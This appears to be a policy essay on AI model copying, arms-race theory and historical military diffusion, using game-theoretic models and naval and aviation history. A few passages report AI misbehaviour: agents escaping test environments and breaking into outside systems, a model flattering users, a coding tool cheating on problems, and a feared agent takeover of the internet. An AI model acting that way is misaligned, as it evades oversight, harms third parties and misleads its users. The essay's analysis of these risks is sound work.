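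Bas and Coe think that such wars should be rare, because few inventions transform the balance of power and states seldom know which one is coming. The exception is a weapon whose effects are already well known, as those of nuclear weapons were to later developers. Nobody has seen superintelligence work, but companies and politicians describe it as a prize that could decide the future. Governments that believe them may act as if they knew its effects.

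### Hidden programmes and mistaken wars

In these models, neither state controls the follower's growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments. A state may decide against such an investment if it expects it to provoke an attack. If its rival can observe the decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war is enough to keep the peace. War becomes possible when the state thinks it might complete the investment before its rival finds out.

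In their model, one state decides whether to build a new capability while another watches. The watcher may fail to detect a capability that was built, but it never gets a false alarm. It then chooses between peace and war. Peace is secure if the chance of going undetected, multiplied by the benefit of the new capability, is no greater than the cost of building it.

When detection is worse than that, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the watcher never attacked without evidence, its rival would build. If the rival always built, the watcher would always attack, and building would be pointless. So each keeps the other guessing. Suppose the capability is worth 0.4 to its builder and costs 0.1, and that war destroys 0.2. The formulas of Debs and Monteiro then give these results:

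| Chance of detecting a programme | Chance that the state builds | Chance of war | Share of wars against a state that was not building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | – |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

When detection is worse, the state builds less often, but war becomes more common because the watcher attacks more often without evidence. If the watcher can detect nothing, half of its wars are mistakes.

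Cheap copying makes deterrence harder. If building costs 0.02 instead of 0.1, the watcher needs a 95 percent chance of detection to deter it, up from 75 percent. Distilling a rival's model is cheaper than inventing a new one and may need fewer visible facilities, so fast copying could lower both the cost of catching up and the chance of detection. Both changes make preventive war more likely in this model.

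Governments may also mistake a commercial project for a military one. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government that thinks this way might see a military programme in any successful start-up. The threat of war would also do little to deter the start-up, which is trying to win customers and may never have considered how a foreign defence ministry would react.

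Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a nuclear weapons programme in which investment is hidden and progress occurs over time. A state that suspects its rival of running such a programme watches it and attacks only when success seems near. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out. The rival may therefore acquire a bomb unexpectedly, a suspected breakthrough may cause a crisis, or the watching state may go to war on a false estimate. Bas and Coe report that a programme's progress and intelligence agencies' beliefs about it explain how most real confrontations of this kind turned out.

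They also found that slowing a programme down or monitoring it more closely can encourage a state to pursue the weapon. This is plausibly because a rival that expects slow progress, or trusts its monitoring, will put off an attack, which makes starting a programme safer. If so, American limits on chip sales may delay Chinese developers and make Washington less anxious, but they might also make a determined effort to catch up look less risky to Beijing.

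Stability also depends on how much a state can build before its rival notices. In *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011), two equal states keep arming until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. If an attacker needs 1.5 times as many arms as the defender, the states stop at three units each, because a fourth would give a ratio of only 4 to 3. If an attacker needs just a 10 percent advantage, they build up to 11 each, and if any advantage is enough, they never stop.

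In this model, large stocks of arms can calm both sides because each hidden addition matters less as the total grows. This reasoning holds for tanks, but AI for cyberattack and defence may be more like the battleships built before the *Dreadnought*, since one hidden breakthrough could make the whole stock obsolete.

### How well the models fit AI

Several of the models' assumptions fit AI poorly. They assume that the leader can act before the shift begins. With today's open-weight models, the leader often learns that a rival has caught up only when the rival publishes its model, too late to prevent the copying. A war might still punish the follower or stop it from building the next model, but it could not restore the lost lead. In Bas and Coe's basic model, peace is secure once both sides have the weapon, because no further shift is coming. In AI, further shifts can follow after a rival catches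 up, although Bas and Coe find that their main results hold when new technologies keep appearing.

The argument also assumes that war would solve the commitment problem that caused it. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) criticizes the standard theory for not explaining how fighting would do this. Fearon avoids the question by assuming that the winner gets the whole prize forever. Victory over an AI power might destroy its data centres but leave its researchers, its published methods and copies of its model weights around the world. If the loser could rebuild in two years, the leader would have fought a war for only a two-year delay. Proposals to sabotage AI projects face the same difficulty.

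The leader's position is even weaker when there are several powers, because defeating one follower doesn't end the threat as it does in the two-state models. Suppose three followers each have an independent 50 percent chance of matching the leader next year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 percent. If the leader destroyed one follower's programme, the chance would still be 75 percent, and the war would have weakened the leader against the other two. Open weights make attacking even less useful, because once one follower succeeds, the others can immediately use its model.

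The leader also has less drastic options than war. Bas and Coe assume that neither side can do much except fight to change the balance of power, which they consider reasonable for weapons as important as the atomic bomb. In AI, the leader can train a better model, restrict chips or block distillation. The American response to Chinese models in 2026 followed this pattern, including calls to restrict their use and the new licensing rule on computing power. A more frightening copy could still lead to war, but this suggests that governments will probably try many other things first.

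These alternatives could become expensive. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a state must spend heavily every year to deter a rival. A war that might end the rivalry can then look cheaper than an endless build-up. A leader that must outspend its followers on data centres every year, only to lose its advantage within months, could eventually reason this way. For now this is speculative, since much of the spending comes from companies that hope to earn it back.

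Fearon also found a peaceful solution to the commitment problem. A rising state can give up some sources of its future strength, and may want to if this prevents an attack. When one European power gained territory, it sometimes did something similar by letting the others make gains too. A follower cannot give back a model it has copied, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. But it could accept a limit on its data centres, which rivals can see and count. The follower would still have the leader's current abilities, but its future growth would be slower and more predictable. This would slow the leader's decline, which is what a worried leader needs most by the arithmetic above.

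The war view is therefore most convincing when a leader expects a large, lasting loss of power within a short time, thinks war can prevent the loss, and does not expect the war to turn nuclear. Copying a frontier model within two months is fast enough to meet the condition about speed, but it is much less clear whether it causes a large and lasting loss of power.

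## The view that close rivals race harder and take fewer precautions

A developer with a rival close behind may spend more on speed and less on testing, and a serious accident in one country could hurt everyone. This risk exists even if no government considers starting a war.

### Why closeness raises effort

Economists study such rivalries as contests, in which competitors spend money to win a prize and cannot recover it if they lose. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth *V*, such as leadership of the AI market. The stronger one spends *x* and the weaker one spends *y*. Better staff or chips make each dollar of the stronger developer's spending count *a* times as much as a dollar of its rival's. Its chance of winning is its share of the total effective effort, so its expected profit is

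*V* × *ax*/(*ax* + *y*) − *x*.

It keeps spending until the last dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *Vay*/(*ax* + *y*)² = 1. The same reasoning for the weaker developer gives *Vax*/(*ax* + *y*)² = 1. Both equations can hold only if *x* = *y*, so each developer spends

*Va*/(1 + *a*)².

| Advantage of the stronger side (*a*) | Each side spends | Stronger side's chance of winning |
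|---|---|---|
| 1 (even) | 0.25*V* | 50% |
| 3 | 0.19*V* | 75% |
| 9 | 0.09*V* | 90% |

A much weaker developer will probably lose no matter how much it spends, so it spends little, and the stronger one can then spend less too. Two equally strong developers together spend half the value of the prize.

Real people are less easily discouraged. In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues ran experiments with two-player contests of this type and found that total effort was greatest when the players had unequal abilities, because the disadvantaged players competed very aggressively. A government that resents being behind in AI might react the same way, so a large lead may calm a race less than the formula suggests.

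### When copying slows the race

The formula has a fixed prize, but fast copying makes the prize smaller. Suppose being ahead earns a developer 10 units a month until its rival catches up. The prize is worth 120 units if catching up takes a year and 20 if it takes two months.

If rivals that used to be unequal (*a* = 9) also become equal, their equality raises spending while the shorter lag lowers it. With a lag of a year, each unequal rival spends 0.09 × 120, or about 11. If they become equal and the lag shrinks to six months, each spends 0.25 × 60 = 15, so the race speeds up. If the lag shrinks to two months, each spends 0.25 × 20 = 5, so the race slows. Because becoming equal multiplies spending by about 2.8, the race slows only if copying cuts the prize to less than 36 percent of its old value.

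Close rivals should therefore race hardest when being first has lasting benefits. Customers might stay with the first company they try, or the first model to automate AI research might help its owner build the next one sooner. But if rivals can quickly take everything the winner gained, a developer may prefer to wait and copy. Research on ordinary industries has found a similar pattern, an inverted U in which competition encourages innovation up to a point and then discourages it.

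*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the extreme case of the copying effect. Several labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

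| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, head starts matter half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, head starts do not matter | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

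Gan borrows the 75 percent assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons matter more than the levels. If every lab published its findings at once, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its own research added, because its findings would move everyone forward.

Gan warns that real publication falls short of this ideal because releases come late and labs keep some work private. But even imperfect copying could greatly weaken the contest. In Gan's figures, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5, while a two-month head start multiplies them by about 1.16. If copying limited every lead to two months, a lab could raise its chance of beating an equal rival from 50 percent to at most about 54 percent.

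This argument holds only if the prize goes to whoever is ahead at the end. If the first lab to reach some threshold wins permanently, a two-month lead is enough.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with such a threshold, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus *s* is highest wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

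When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to be less safe by *Δ*, so its AI would work with probability *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these are equal, which gives

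*s* = *Δ*/*e*.

The size of the lead limits how many precautions the leader can take without losing the race. If teams think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.5 runs a 50 percent risk of disaster, and one with a lead of 0.1 runs a 90 percent risk.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these overall risks of disaster for *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| Number of teams | Teams know no one's capability, even their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
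|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. So does giving teams more information about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. But adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is about 0.5 percent with five teams, compared with 2 percent with two.

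Fast copying seems to make this race more dangerous because it brings more teams near the front and narrows the lead, and published weights let each team see what the others can do. But it may also reduce enmity, since losing is less terrible if the loser can copy the winner's AI a few weeks later. If copying halved both the lead (*Δ*) and the enmity (*e*), the leader would take exactly as many precautions as before.

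Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion about knowledge. They model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, both racing and restraint are possible, and the outcome depends on the firms' expectations. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can restrain themselves without a government. Under restraint, the firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader goes a certain distance past the safety threshold and then pauses. Once the firms are level, they pause together, provided they are not too far past the threshold.

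Hiding capabilities makes this restraint harder, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety only once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to take more risk. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use the same knowledge to respond quickly to cheating. Ordinary competition between AI companies, which release new models every few months, is more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, though a final sprint towards a system that might put its developer far ahead of everyone else would be more like *Racing to the Precipice*.

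### When two countries face a dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply similar reasoning to governments in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organization RAND. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme without knowing the other's choice. The first to build AGI receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B* as the technology spreads. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents shared dangers such as loss of control. If both choose the same programme, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *q*, which is less than half.

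Accelerating alone raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − *q*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is less than *c*, mutual caution is also stable, but each country still wants to accelerate if it expects the other to.

Suppose *A* = 100, *B* = 40, *q* = 0.2 and *c* = 10. Accelerating alone brings 0.3 × 60 = 18, which is more than *c*, so both countries accelerate. Now suppose fast copying raises the second country's benefit to 80, narrowing the difference between winning and losing. Accelerating alone then brings only 0.3 × 20 = 6, so two cautious countries have no reason to accelerate. Closeness has the opposite effect, because skipping tests is more likely to change who finishes first when the countries are nearly level.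 RAND's model therefore contains the same two effects as the contest calculation.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds, in which each round has some chance of producing AGI and countries earn ordinary returns from AI until then. With the original numbers, a country that accelerates alone gets a net benefit of 8 if AGI arrives in that round. To keep both countries cautious, normal development must earn about 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone if the chance of AGI is 10 percent, and 8 more if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI seems closer, which is also when governments would most want it.

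Root (2026) reaches a gloomier result in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, the United States and China choose whether to sabotage each other, and mutual sabotage is the equilibrium even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control.

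Both papers suggest that a government's estimate of the shared danger matters as much as the size of the lead. But the race may affect that estimate. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable.

### Do close rivals really cut corners?

There is little direct evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play an AI race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

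The data did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 and that personal attitudes to risk would explain who took chances. Further analysis found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent did. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, although this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Setbacks in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt others. The experiment therefore gives modest support to the idea that racers copy each other's risk-taking.

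Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks companies already behave this way. In his chapter in the September 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside experts had only days or weeks to test new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures could explain some of this. But if they explained all of it, companies would have fixed more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and Anthropic's coding tool sometimes cheated on programming problems.

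Security may suffer too. Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading companies were years away from reliable protection against skilled state hackers, but notes that the same companies expected to build extremely capable systems in months to years. Poor security makes copying easier, and if copying adds to the pressure to hurry, companies have even less time to improve security.

This evidence is suggestive, but it does not show whether a two-month lead results in less testing than a one-year lead. Much of the pressure Brundage describes comes from other American companies and would remain even if every Chinese developer disappeared.

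At least one company in a close race has paused, though only after its AI agents caused trouble. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI then lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

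### The dreadnought race

The naval race between Britain and Germany is a well-documented case of a leader whose invention helped its rival catch up. In 1905 Britain had more than forty battleships, about twice as many as Germany, and Germany had little hope of matching that number. HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, made all the older battleships second-rate and left Britain only one ship ahead in the type that now mattered.

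British leaders knew this could happen, but American and Japanese designers were already working on similar ships, so holding back would probably not have preserved Britain's old lead for long. Britain also had the shipyards to build a new lead. When Germany's first dreadnought entered service in October 1909, almost three years after the original, Britain had four dreadnoughts and three battlecruisers. The battlecruisers were faster than the dreadnoughts and had similar guns.

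Germany had meanwhile decided to start four large ships a year. British ministers warned in 1909 that it might have 17 such ships by the spring of 1912. The navy wanted six new ships that year, and ministers who were worried about the cost offered four, but after a public outcry Britain ordered eight. Germany turned out to have nine in the spring of 1912. By August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, and Germany had 17.

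The race largely fits the contest formula. Both sides spent more when the new type of ship made the outcome seem open. From 1912 Germany started fewer ships each year, partly because it had fallen behind and partly because its army needed the money. Winston Churchill, who then ran the British navy, proposed that both countries stop building for a year, but Germany did not agree, since it was behind and had little reason to freeze the number of ships.

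Ignorance also made the race more expensive, since Britain was responding to ships that Germany had not built. Published AI models could prevent some mistakes like this. More importantly, a copied model can cost far less than the original, while a German dreadnought cost about as much as a British one. A leader in AI therefore cannot be as confident as Britain was of outbuilding a rival that has copied its design.

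The naval race offers less support for the claim about precautions. Three British battlecruisers blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, partly because their crews had ignored rules for handling explosives so they could fire faster. They took that risk more because the navy emphasized rapid fire than because of the race to build ships.

### The dispute over slowing down

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States should try to avoid a close race, and that stricter controls on chips and distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that if Chinese developers were level or just behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It adds that only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. Anthropic repeated the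 call in July, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

The formula *s* = *Δ*/*e* supports the idea that a larger lead allows more caution. But a lead over China does not reduce rivalry among American companies, and Gan's figures suggest that even two or three labs may race dangerously. A lasting lead would also give China more reason to consider an attack, so a policy meant to reduce accidents could make war more likely.

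By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted the leaders to slow down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown that groups of agents could behave like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and speed limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies used them for safety research.

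The heads of other leading American AI companies soon voiced support, but Beijing did not. The essay had also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

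Some American critics were suspicious for a similar reason. Fudenberg and Koh mention the objection that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits. A company that is ahead does benefit commercially if everyone slows down and the ranking stays the same. That interest is a reason to check its argument carefully, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits. Gan objects that the accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab still gains as much from hurrying as it did before. It would not be enough for one lab to slow down on its own either, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

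Many Americans worry that slowing down would let China overtake them. Parrack replies that America's main advantage is its roughly ninefold lead in computing power, while its lead in research is only a few months. A leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast. If the two labs were equally capable, the American lab could match the Chinese one with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. Parrack adds that avoiding accidents may save as much time as precautions take, and that a lead isn't real if spies can steal it overnight.

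Parrack and Anthropic disagree about how much a lead of a few months matters. *2028* treats model intelligence as the most important part of the competition, because a government could put a new military capability into use within weeks. Parrack thinks the ability to run many more copies would protect the United States even if China's models were equally good. That argument depends on American chip controls. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described those controls as caught between strict enforcement and deal-making with Beijing, and expected a compromise.

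*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation in November with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It also continued to support export controls and welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

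Fast copying could make slowing down easier than this debate suggests. A follower that learns mainly from the leader's models will also slow down when the leader does, because it will have less to copy. This would not restrain a rival that can make the same discoveries by itself, and it is uncertain how much of China's progress depends on copying.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to slow China's progress in order to get a deal in which both countries slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower keeps racing until it catches up, and only then do both sides pause. If governments behave similarly, a lead of 12 to 24 months would give American companies more time for testing but delay any Chinese agreement to slow down.

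## The view that copying a model does not copy power

A state that copies its rival's model may not gain roughly its rival's strength, although both those who hope that copying keeps the peace and those who fear that it leads to war assume that it does. In the history of military technology, states have often got very different results from the same weapons, because some could afford many more or reorganized their forces to use them better.

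### What adoption takes

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on what each unit costs and how much an armed force must change its recruiting, training and operations to adopt it. The greater either demand is, the more slowly the innovation spreads and the fewer states attempt it. Horowitz calls a state's ability to meet both demands its adoption capacity.

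High costs favour rich states and so tend to preserve the existing ranking. When an innovation requires deep organizational change, whoever masters it first gets a longer lead. Such change can also hurt the strongest states, whose armed forces have the most invested in the old way of fighting. The theory's prediction therefore differs for each combination of cost and organizational change. The AI examples in the table are illustrations that do not come from the book.

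| Cost per unit | Organizational change | Prediction | Horowitz's case | Comparable use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Few states adopt it, and the first to master it keeps a long lead | Aircraft carriers | Running an army's planning and supply on millions of copies |
| High | Low | Rich states adopt it and stay on top | Nuclear weapons | Training a frontier model |
| Low | High | Flexible newcomers gain on rich states that cannot change | Suicide terrorism | A small army rebuilding its staff around a downloaded model |
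| Low | Low | It spreads fast, and being first brings little | None | A hacking unit switching to a better model |

Of the two expensive uses of AI in the table, open weights spare a follower only the training.

Organizational capacity is hard to measure. Horowitz looks at how narrowly a force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without a lost war or a change of regime. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* objects that these measures are vague enough to make the theory circular, because a navy's capacity can simply be inferred from whether it succeeded. It adds that states which want a weapon badly enough may get it even if they lack this capacity, as North Korea did with the atomic bomb. Both objections are fair, and they are a reason to look at what went wrong inside the navies that failed with carriers.

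### The navy that invented the carrier

Britain had a long head start in carrier aviation. In July 1918 seven fighters took off from HMS *Furious* and destroyed two German airships in their sheds. HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flat deck, entered service that September. Admiral David Beatty had already proposed attacking the German fleet in harbour with about 120 torpedo bombers, but the war ended before the navy had the aircraft or the ships.

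Japan and the United States started later. About thirty British instructors went to Japan in 1921 to teach naval flying, and the first Japanese carrier, the *Hōshō*, entered service in December 1922. The American navy had converted a coal ship into its first carrier, USS *Langley*, earlier that year.

The Americans then worked out what carriers were good for, largely through games and exercises. War games at the Naval War College suggested that a carrier's power depended on how many aircraft it could launch at once. Joseph Reeves, who took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925, made the *Langley*'s crew park aircraft on the deck and clear landing space faster, and raised the number aboard from about a dozen to three dozen or more. In an exercise in January 1929, the much larger USS *Saratoga* left the main fleet and sent about 70 aircraft on a mock attack against the Panama Canal.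 The umpires ruled that the attack had succeeded but that the defenders had sunk the *Saratoga*.

Britain, meanwhile, had moved most of the people who understood naval flying out of its navy. In April 1918 the government merged the navy's air service, with some 55,000 people and almost 3,000 aircraft, into the new Royal Air Force, which cared more about bombers. The navy did not regain full control of its aircraft until May 1939. Its admirals were the best in the world at fighting with battleships. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* recounts that they at first valued carriers mostly for aircraft that could spot for the battleships' guns. British crews also kept aircraft in the hangar below deck, so each ship carried fewer. Some of this was sensible, because Britain expected to fight within reach of land-based bombers and so gave its newest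 carriers armoured hangars, which took up space and weight.

When war began in September 1939, Britain had seven aircraft carriers, more than Japan's six or the United States' five, but its navy had only 232 front-line aircraft, many of them slow biplanes.

Japan was the first to mass its carriers. It put them into a single fleet in April 1941, and that December six of them sent about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor and sank or damaged all eight American battleships there. Britain had disabled three Italian battleships in a similar attack at Taranto in November 1940, but with 21 aircraft from one carrier. The United States copied the Japanese practice and then used it on a much larger scale. Fifteen American carriers with about 900 aircraft fought in the Philippine Sea in June 1944. The four carriers that Britain sent to Okinawa in 1945 had about 220 aircraft, little more than two large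 American carriers held.

Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* attributes Britain's decline to command structure and doctrine, and the American success to learning in combat. This explains Britain's position in 1939 better than in 1945, because by 1945 American shipyards had built carriers faster than Britain could have under any doctrine. Money and organization both mattered, which is broadly consistent with the theory.

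### Two late followers

The Soviet Union never built an aircraft carrier comparable to the American ones, even though it had German experience to study and money to spend, as Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's book, points out. Its first ship that could operate jets, the *Kiev*, entered service in 1975, and three more of the class followed. Their jets took off vertically, which used so much fuel that they could carry little and fly only short distances. The *Admiral Kuznetsov*, the first Soviet carrier for ordinary jets, arrived at the end of 1990, when the United States had about fifteen large carriers. A year later the Soviet Union collapsed, leaving a sister ship, the *Varyag*, unfinished in Ukraine.

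Horowitz attributes the failure to the difficulty of running the ship, launching and recovering aircraft, and coordinating with the rest of the fleet all at once. But the Soviet Union also had less use for carriers. Its leaders long preferred submarines and missiles, which could threaten American carriers and cost far less. The case therefore supports the theory less strongly than Britain's does.

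China avoided much of the engineering by buying existing hardware. A Hong Kong businessman acquired the *Varyag*'s hull in 1998, supposedly for a floating casino, and China obtained a prototype of the Soviet carrier fighter from Ukraine. The refitted ship entered service as the *Liaoning* in 2012, and a Chinese-built sister ship, the *Shandong*, followed in 2019. The *Fujian*, China's first carrier with catapults, joined the fleet in November 2025. Even with a hull and an aircraft to copy, China needed 14 years from the hull's purchase to put its first carrier into service and 27 to have three. The United States had eleven at the end of 2025. In 2018, two decades into the effort, Horowitz judged that the Chinese navy was only beginning to build real competence.

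Anyone can download an AI model in a day, whereas a navy has to wait for an aircraft carrier to be built. But a country that copies a model still needs years to learn to use it, as a navy does with a carrier.

### Why blueprints are not enough

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become harder to imitate. Imperial Germany soon built a match for the *Dreadnought*. A century later, China still struggled to equal American stealth fighters, despite foreign investment, open trade and a large espionage effort. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to the growing complexity of weapons, which they say has made imitation harder by more than globalization has made it easier.

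Simple arithmetic shows how complexity could have that effect. An F-35 fighter has more than 300,000 parts. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws were independent, about 26 percent of the aircraft would have at least one. To get that below 1 percent, a manufacturer would have to make each part about thirty times less likely to have a fatal flaw. A copyist who gets almost everything right can therefore still end up with an aircraft that crashes. In an interview with Gady (2019), Mauro Gilli gave examples of mistakes that can ruin a weapon, such as slightly impure turbine blades or too much chloroform in the water used to rinse a weld.

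Stolen designs often leave out how to avoid such mistakes, because engineers know it from practice and never write it down. Scholars call this tacit knowledge. The Gillis, writing in War on the Rocks, quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Mauro Gilli told Gady that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

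China has since built hundreds of its J-20 stealth fighters and fitted the later ones with Chinese engines. Complexity seems to have delayed China by decades but not stopped it, roughly as the Gillis expected.

Their argument applies poorly to the model itself. A jet engine that fails once in a thousand flights is unacceptable, but a model that scores one percent below its rival on a coding test is nearly as useful, so distillation doesn't have to be precise. Weights also reverse Carter's rule. Nobody can write down how a frontier model recognizes a flaw in a program, but the skill is stored in a file that a thief can copy exactly. The argument applies much better to the things around the model, including advanced chips, the machines that make them, and weapons that must work with AI while an enemy jams their signals.

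### The long spread of electricity

Horowitz compared AI with electricity and expected such broadly useful technologies to spread quickly and narrow military gaps. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) accepts the comparison but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It studies general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, find uses almost everywhere, and produce large benefits only after many other things change. When factory owners replaced a central steam engine with one electric motor, they saved little energy. The large gains came only after they gave each machine its own motor.

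Electricity changed militaries in a similar way. It brought them searchlights, wireless, submarines that could run underwater and devices for aiming guns, but the changes took many decades to reach every branch. It also made the civilian factories that produced weapons more productive. To get all of this, a military needed an economy with electrical engineers, manufacturers and power stations.

Russia had too few of them. Its military was inventive enough to pioneer the jamming of enemy radio in combat in 1904. But Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930, and it never took full advantage of electricity in that period. Ding and Dafoe also compare the two countries' adoption of submarines, a narrower technology, to check whether Russia was slow to adopt all new technology.

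If AI follows this pattern, building a model first will matter less than using models well in hospitals, shipyards and supply depots. That does not necessarily favour the United States. China has an enormous manufacturing base, and *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) describes the competition as moving from test scores towards robots and factories. America's clearest material advantage is computing power.

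### Equal models, unequal numbers

Estimates of that advantage vary. Segal's figures for May 2025 imply that the United States had five times China's compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, a ratio of more than six to one. In October, 何 (2026) reported the most recent count, by the research group Epoch AI, in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI found that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent. China owned 18 percent of the chips, so its average chip had about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Parrack, writing for the research organization Forethought, uses a ratio of nine to one.

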